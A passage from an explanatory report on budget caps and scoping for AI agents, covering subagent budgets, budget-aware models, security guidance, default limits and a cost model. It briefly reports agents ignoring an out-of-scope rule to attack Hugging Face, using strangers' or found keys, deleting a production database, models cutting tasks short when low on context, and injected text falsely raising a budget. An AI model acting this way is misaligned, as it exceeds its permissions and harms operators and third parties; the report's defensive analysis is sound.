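Narrowing prevents a subagent from receiving more than its parent has, but it doesn't make the subagents' shares add up. Suppose an agent with $50 starts three subagents. If it gives each of them $10 and keeps $20, the most the group can spend is

$20 + 3 × $10 = $50

If it copies its own limit to each subagent instead, and the service counts each agent's spending separately, the most they can spend is

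4 × $50 = $200

Every one of these credentials passes the narrowing test, because no subagent has a higher limit than its parent.

An online demonstration called *An agent that cannot overspend* has the same gap to close. A team leader with €100 gives a worker €40, and the worker tries to spend €30 twice. The system allows the first payment but refuses the second, which would have brought the worker's total to €60, so it enforces the worker's cap. But the leader could give four workers €40 each, or €160 in total, and the system would keep their spending within the original €100 only if it also counted that spending against the leader's cap.

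The group stays within its budget if every agent follows one rule. With a budget of B, own spending of s and subagent budgets of b₁ to bₖ, the rule is

s + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B

A subagent that starts others follows the same rule with its own budget, so it and its subagents together can't spend more than its parent gave it. This holds at every level, so all the agents combined can't spend more than the original $50.

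Software outside the agents has to enforce this, because a confused or manipulated agent could commit the same money twice. The reserve-and-settle method for model calls also works here if the software reserves a subagent's whole budget.

Fixed shares can still divide the money badly. One subagent may run out at $10 when it needed $12, while another finishes with $7 left. The operator can avoid this by having the service charge all spending to a single $50 balance. Copying the credential then can't push total spending past $50, but one subagent stuck in a loop can use up the whole balance.

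Combining the two probably works best for many jobs. The operator could cap each subagent at $20 and the whole group at $50. A subagent that needs $12 can then finish, and one stuck in a loop leaves at least $30 for the others.

### Telling an agent its budget

The limits so far rely on something outside the agent to enforce them. An operator can also tell the model how much budget it has left and hope that it plans accordingly. Research suggests that this information changes how models behave, but not reliably enough to replace enforcement.

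Tengxiao Liu and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested the effect of showing agents their remaining budget in a 2025 paper, *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They gave agents difficult web research questions and a limited number of tool calls. Raising the limit alone soon stopped improving results, because the agents didn't plan around it. The researchers then added a short message showing how many calls the agent had used and how many remained. Agents with this message reached about the same accuracy with 40.4% fewer searches and 19.9% fewer page visits, and the total cost fell by 31.3%.

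The researchers also built a fuller system that used the remaining budget to decide whether to pursue a lead or try another one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it answered 24.6% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, while a standard agent answered 12.6%. On another set of search questions, the figures were 27.0% and 20.5%. The system also planned and checked its answers better, so the gains can't all be attributed to the budget information. The models are more than a year old, and current ones may need less help.

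A model can exceed a token budget even when the prompt states it. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Tingxu Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model used 258 tokens to answer a question. When told to use fewer than 50, it used 86, and when told to use fewer than 10, it used 157. The experiment tested single answers, not agents with tools.

Models can also become too careful with a limited resource. In 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked how much room remained in its context. When its estimate was low, the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, and it often underestimated how much room it had. Cognition responded by giving the model a much larger context and using only part of it. An agent that tracks its spending might similarly skip its tests to save a few cents.

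Qing Ye and Jing Tan's *Agent Contracts* (2026) combines task instructions with limits that software enforces. A contract specifies what the agent should produce, how much it may use, when it must stop and what counts as success. It also requires that subagents' budgets add up to no more than their parent's. In the paper's tests, contracts cut token use by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525 in a repetitive workflow, and no group of agents broke the budget rule.

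The 90% saving depends partly on how much the agents wasted without a contract, so an operator whose agents already waste little should expect a smaller saving. The lower variance may matter more to someone setting a budget. If most runs cost $5 but a few cost $500, the operator must either budget for the expensive runs or accept that the cap will interrupt them.

A budget that exists only in the prompt is also easy to lose. An attacker could inject an instruction claiming that the operator has raised the limit, or the software could leave the figure out when it summarizes the conversation. Even an agent that remembers its budget may decide to ignore it, as OpenAI's agents did when they noted that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and then carried on.

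An agent that doesn't know about an enforced $10 limit may spend all $10 on the first half of a job and have nothing useful to deliver when the service cuts it off. Bedrock's new spending limits avoid this by including the remaining budget in each response. An operator could also tell the agent that it has $8 and enforce a limit of $10, which would leave $2 to finish the work if the agent runs slightly over.

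## Default limits tested against the cases

Many operators who can enforce a limit never choose an amount, so they depend on the default. Security agencies and standards bodies have published plenty of advice on agents, but almost none of it is specific enough to serve as a default budget.

### What public guidance recommends

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, comes closest. Its list for language model applications includes unbounded consumption, which covers denial of wallet and other uncontrolled use of a model. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommended quotas, timeouts and limits on the total number of actions, but no spending cap. The August 2026 edition calls for hard spending caps, cost controls that count tokens, and circuit breakers that stop loops and runaway chains of calls, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a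 summary by the security-testing company Citadelo.

OWASP moved the risk from tenth place to sixth in the new edition. A community vote still decides most of the ranking, and data on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases count for a quarter. Those databases mostly list software flaws. An operator whose agent ran up a bill with a valid key may have no flaw to report, so the data probably exclude many of the losses a budget would prevent.

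OWASP's separate list for agents introduces a principle of "least agency", according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. An operator should give an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. That is a good argument for a small budget, but it doesn't specify an amount.

Government advice is more detailed about permissions than about money. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to limit each agent to the access its task requires. It also says that credentials should expire when the job ends and that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. An agent that is uncertain should by default stop and pass the problem to a person. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide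 which actions need approval.

The guidance recommends rate limits to interrupt long tasks, but no cap on spending. In one of its scenarios, which resembles the accounting agent's loop, agents keep replanning and handing subtasks to one another until they strain the system's resources. On a metered cloud service, the system might handle the load, and the operator would be billed for the extra usage instead.

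Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents acted without authorisation. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime and using proxies to keep them away from the agent. It also counts API keys as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage the agent could do if something goes wrong. The NCSC says operators should be able to halt an agent at once, which may mean cutting its connection to the model as well as stopping its program. Turner mentions no spending cap.

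The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. The paper sets no defaults and doesn't mention budgets. NIST also plans sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents under *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but the project's only posted outline concerns predictive AI.

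A budget is a partial answer to Booth and colleagues' question, because an operator may not know which actions a job will require but usually has some idea of what the finished job is worth.

The most specific advice comes from *A Company Just Accidentally Spent $500 Million on Claude in One Month*, a nocode.tech post for people who build software without programming. It suggests capping a client's project at £50 a month and stopping after three retries. Government agencies have a reason to avoid such figures, because £50 would be too high for the tyre shop and far too low for OpenAI. They could still recommend a formula, such as a multiple of the customer's past use.

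### A candidate set of defaults

The following set combines the published advice with what went wrong in the cases. The amounts are illustrative.

- **A hard cap per day and per task.** The daily cap is ten times average daily spending. A task gets $50 unless the operator chooses another amount.
- **An expiry date.** The agent's credentials stop working when the task ends, and after a week at the latest.
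- **A narrow scope.** The credentials work only with named services, models and server sizes.
- **A limit on subagents.** The agent can start eight over the whole task, including any that its subagents start.
- **No automatic refill.** An empty prepaid balance stays empty until a person tops it up.
- **Human approval for any increase.** Neither the agent nor an automatic rule can raise a limit.
- **Limits the agent cannot edit.** The settings sit in an account that none of the agent's credentials can change.

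InfoQ recommends running each agent in its own AWS account, which makes several of these limits easier to apply. The operator can then block large servers and unused models for that agent without affecting anything else.

Human approval is necessary because a cap that adjusts itself can follow a thief upward. Suppose a system resets the daily cap each night to ten times the average of the last 30 days, and a thief spends up to the cap every day. Starting from normal use of $6 a day, the cap after t days, for the first 30 days, is

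$6 + $54 × (4/3)ᵗ

It starts at $60, passes $400 after a week and reaches about $3,000 after two weeks. The providers' tiers have a milder form of this problem because they rise with a customer's payments.

### The set applied to the cases

The table assumes that the provider or a broker reserves the cost of each call in advance, so billing lag can't push spending past the limit. It also assumes that the limits wouldn't have changed what anyone, including the thieves, tried to do.

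| Case | Reported loss | Limit that acts first | Loss that would remain | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican startup | $82,314 | Daily cap | About $60 a day | The same amount every day until somebody deletes the key |
| Brazilian tyre shop | About $14,000 | Scope | None on Gemini | Strangers' map requests |
| Agency on Bedrock | $14,000 | Scope, then daily cap | About $5 a day | Strangers' use of Haiku |
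| METR | About $600,000 in credits | Expiry after a week | Up to about $200,000 | Theft that looks like normal use |
| Jet Night's victim | Nearly $1 million | Daily cap | Ten times normal use, which nobody has published | Thieves who can change the cap |
| DN42 agent | $6,531 | Scope, then task cap | At most $50 | A pointless scan from small servers |
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Task cap | $50, or about 15 calls | Disruption to live transactions |
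| Codex job with 826 child tasks | $78,000 (estimate) | Subagent limit or task cap | At most $50 | Work nobody asked for, up to the cap |
| dev112's Codex session | About $453 | None on the agent's own budget | Up to the combined caps on the keys it finds | All spending on a key without a cap |
| Lobstar Wilde | About $442,000 | Task cap | $50 | Another small gift to the next stranger |
| PocketOS | Production database | Scope, if Railway enforces it | None | The whole deletion, if Railway doesn't |
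| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Access to outside systems | None | All of it | Use of strangers' credentials |

The default limits work best for small customers with steady use. The Mexican startup normally spent about $6 a day, so its daily cap would have been $60, and a two-day theft would have cost $120, or $180 if it spanned three calendar days. If the cap relied on billing figures that were ten minutes old, each day's loss would have been about $346. Either way, the startup's own requests would have started to fail on the first day, alerting it to the theft.

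If nobody investigated, a thief could still take $60 a day, or $1,800 a month, indefinitely. A monthly cap at three times normal use would reduce that to $540. It would also interfere less with ordinary work than a daily cap at the same multiple, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out over a month.

Widespread caps would also make stolen keys less valuable to resellers. If every stolen key were capped at $60 a day, a mixer would need nearly 17,000 of them to use $1 million worth of models in a day. Leaked keys are common enough that a determined reseller might find that many, but checking and replacing them would take much more effort.

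The limit on subagents adds little financial protection if they all share the task's budget. In the Codex account, the average child task would have cost about $94, so a $50 cap would have stopped the job before it paid for one average child task. A limit on subagents can still give an early warning, because the ninth request to start one can reach a person before the budget is spent. It also stops an agent from splitting a small budget among so many subagents that none can finish.

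### Large accounts and other people's keys

The daily cap would probably have done nothing for METR. Suppose a customer normally spends N a day, the cap is m times that amount, and a thief spends x a day on top. The cap never stops the theft if N + x is at most m × N, or

N ≥ x ÷ (m − 1)

METR's thief used $28,600 a day. A cap at ten times normal use would not have stopped the theft if METR normally used more than about $3,200 a day. Six people using agents at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher would use more than that.

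A cap set at a smaller multiple of normal use suits a large customer better, because the combined use of many people usually stays closer to its average than one person's does. A cap at twice normal use would have limited the theft from METR unless METR normally used at least $28,600 a day. But METR's evaluations are large and irregular, so this cap might have interrupted them often.

METR would have gained more from giving the researcher's agents their own key with a $50 budget enforced by a broker. The thief could then have used at most $50 worth of credits, however much the rest of METR was using.

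The company that was charged nearly $1 million in the Jet Night case may have had a similar problem. If it normally spent $10,000 a day, its cap would have been $100,000, and the thieves would have reached it in 48 minutes at their average rate. Some thieves in Google's cases held credentials that let them create new accounts inside the victim's cloud, and such credentials may also let them change a cap. Credentials used by programs or given to agents therefore must not be able to change these settings.

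An agent that finds another key, as dev112's Codex session did, is no longer limited by its own budget. The best default against this is to cap every key, so that a limit applies even if the owner didn't expect an agent to find the key. If the session's two keys had each allowed $50 a day, it could have spent about $100 in a day instead of $453.

Spending caps don't help with strangers' keys or with actions that cost almost nothing, so the PocketOS and Hugging Face cases call for narrow scope and isolation instead. The NCSC advises operators to block an agent's network access by default where possible and to permit only the connections it needs. Any set of defaults for agents should include that rule, even though it isn't a spending limit.

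### Heavy spending that people intend

A simple rule would wrongly stop the spending of OpenAI's researchers. According to The News International, the median researcher hardly used coding agents at the start of 2026 but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, while the top tenth passed $7,000. OpenAI's actual costs were probably lower.

Everyone in the top tenth would have hit a cap of ten times the median, or about $6,000. A cap based on each researcher's own use in January would have stopped most of them well before August. From OpenAI's point of view, the increase was a success, since its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every eight-hour day a person worked.

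Some deliberate spending is still wasteful. Amazon and Meta closed internal leaderboards that ranked employees by AI use, because staff were using models to climb the ranking. A cap limits that kind of use and useful work alike, but if employees have to request a higher limit, a manager can at least ask what the extra money is for.

The largest reported bill of this kind is also one of the worst documented. Many retellings say a company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month. nocode.tech traces the story to Axios, which cited one AI consultant describing an unnamed client. Nobody has published an invoice or named the company. nocode.tech first attributes the bill to employee licences without usage limits, then to raw API access, which is a different product with different controls.

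The amount is possible, but it would take an enormous organisation. It equals about $16.7 million a day, which would take nearly 28,000 people using as much as OpenAI's median researcher, or about 2,400 people each using $7,000 a day, weekends included. If the client used the API, it must have had individually arranged terms, since Anthropic's highest standard tier stops at $200,000 a month. Even if the figure is right, the story doesn't show that the spending was out of control. Thousands of employees may have used the product as their employer encouraged, without anyone adding up the cost.

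### A simple model for choosing a cap

A low cap interrupts legitimate work, and a high one allows larger losses. Let C be the daily cap and s the cost of wrongly stopping a day's work. On any given day, a runaway that spends up to the cap happens with probability q. Legitimate demand varies from day to day with probability density f, so f(C) is roughly the chance that demand lands in the dollar just above C. The expected cost per day is

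s × P(demand > C) + q × C

Raising the cap by a dollar saves s × f(C) on average by preventing some wrongful stops, and adds q to the expected loss from runaways. At the best cap, these are equal:

s × f(C) = q

The density also has to be falling at that point, or the solution is the worst nearby cap instead of the best. If s × f(C) is smaller than q at every C, the cheapest cap is zero, which means not running the agent.

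As an example, take a small business whose legitimate use averages $6 a day and follows an exponential distribution, in which larger amounts become steadily less likely. Its density is

f(C) = (1/6) × e^(−C/6)

Suppose a wrongful stop costs the business $200 and a runaway happens on one day in a thousand, or about once every three years. Then

C = 6 × ln(200 ÷ (0.001 × 6)) ≈ $62

That is close to ten times average use. The match depends on the numbers chosen, but the best cap changes little with them. It would rise by only $14 if a wrongful stop cost $2,000 instead of $200, or if runaways were ten times rarer. This is useful because nobody publishes how often accounts suffer runaways, so an operator can only guess q.

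The pattern of demand matters more. Suppose the average is still $6, but the business has occasional very busy days, so that demand is always at least $3 and has density

f(C) = 18 ÷ C³

With the original s and q, the best cap is the cube root of 3.6 million, or about $153, which is more than 25 times average use. A business that occasionally runs a large job therefore needs a much looser daily cap than one that spends a little every day, unless it keeps the low cap and approves a separate budget for each large job.

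A low cap costs less when somebody can approve more spending quickly. If the limit can be raised within minutes, a wrongful stop might cost only $5, and the best cap in the exponential example falls to about $40. Overnight, the same stop could last until somebody wakes up. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are available to watch the agent. Those people could also approve more spending.

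The model assumes that the owner notices a runaway within a day. If it would continue for T days, the expected loss is T times as large, and the condition becomes

s × f(C) = q × T

For a theft that lasts three weeks, as METR's did, the best daily cap in the exponential example is about $44 instead of $62. The longer a theft is likely to go unnoticed, the lower the cap should be.

### Who should set the defaults

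Providers are best placed to set a default cap on an account or a key. Their caps stop thieves as well as agents, and providers have the billing history to calculate normal use. A default cap could have helped the startup, the tyre shop and the agency without their knowing they were at risk. Letting customers raise the cap by logging in would also answer much of the objection that caps cause outages, especially if the provider warns them well before they reach it.

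But a provider that introduced low default caps when its competitors didn't might lose customers who blamed it for interruptions. Providers also can't easily tell where one task ends and the next begins.

Agent software has that information. It can ask the user for a budget at the start of a job, count spending by all built-in subagents toward it, and stop at the limit with a partial result and an explanation. This would suit the accounting agent and the Codex job with 826 child tasks, where no thief was involved. A default of $50 per task would annoy some users, but a user who is present can approve more in a few seconds.

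A thief with a copied key can ignore a default budget enforced by the agent's software, and so can an agent that finds a way around that software. The NCSC warns organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Agent makers also compete on how much their products can finish without help, so they have a reason to set the default budget high or leave it out.

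A law could apply the same default to every provider, so that none would lose customers by going first. The European Union did this for mobile phones after travellers came home to huge bills for using data abroad. From July 2010, phone companies had to warn customers at 80% of a monthly data roaming limit and cut off roaming at the limit, which was about €50 unless the customer had chosen otherwise.

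The comparison supports a default limit that customers can change, but a fixed amount would work less well for cloud services. Losing data for an evening harms a traveller less than losing its website harms a company, and cloud customers differ far more in size than phone customers do. A fixed limit such as $50 could protect new accounts, which have no history, and a multiple of past use could protect the rest. A law could leave the exact multiple to regulators, since model prices and ordinary usage change much faster than legislation.

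A law could also make providers pay for spending beyond the cap. A general rule for scope would be much harder to write, because the right permissions depend on the job. A legislature can require Railway to let customers limit what an access token can delete, but only PocketOS could have known that its token was for managing domains.
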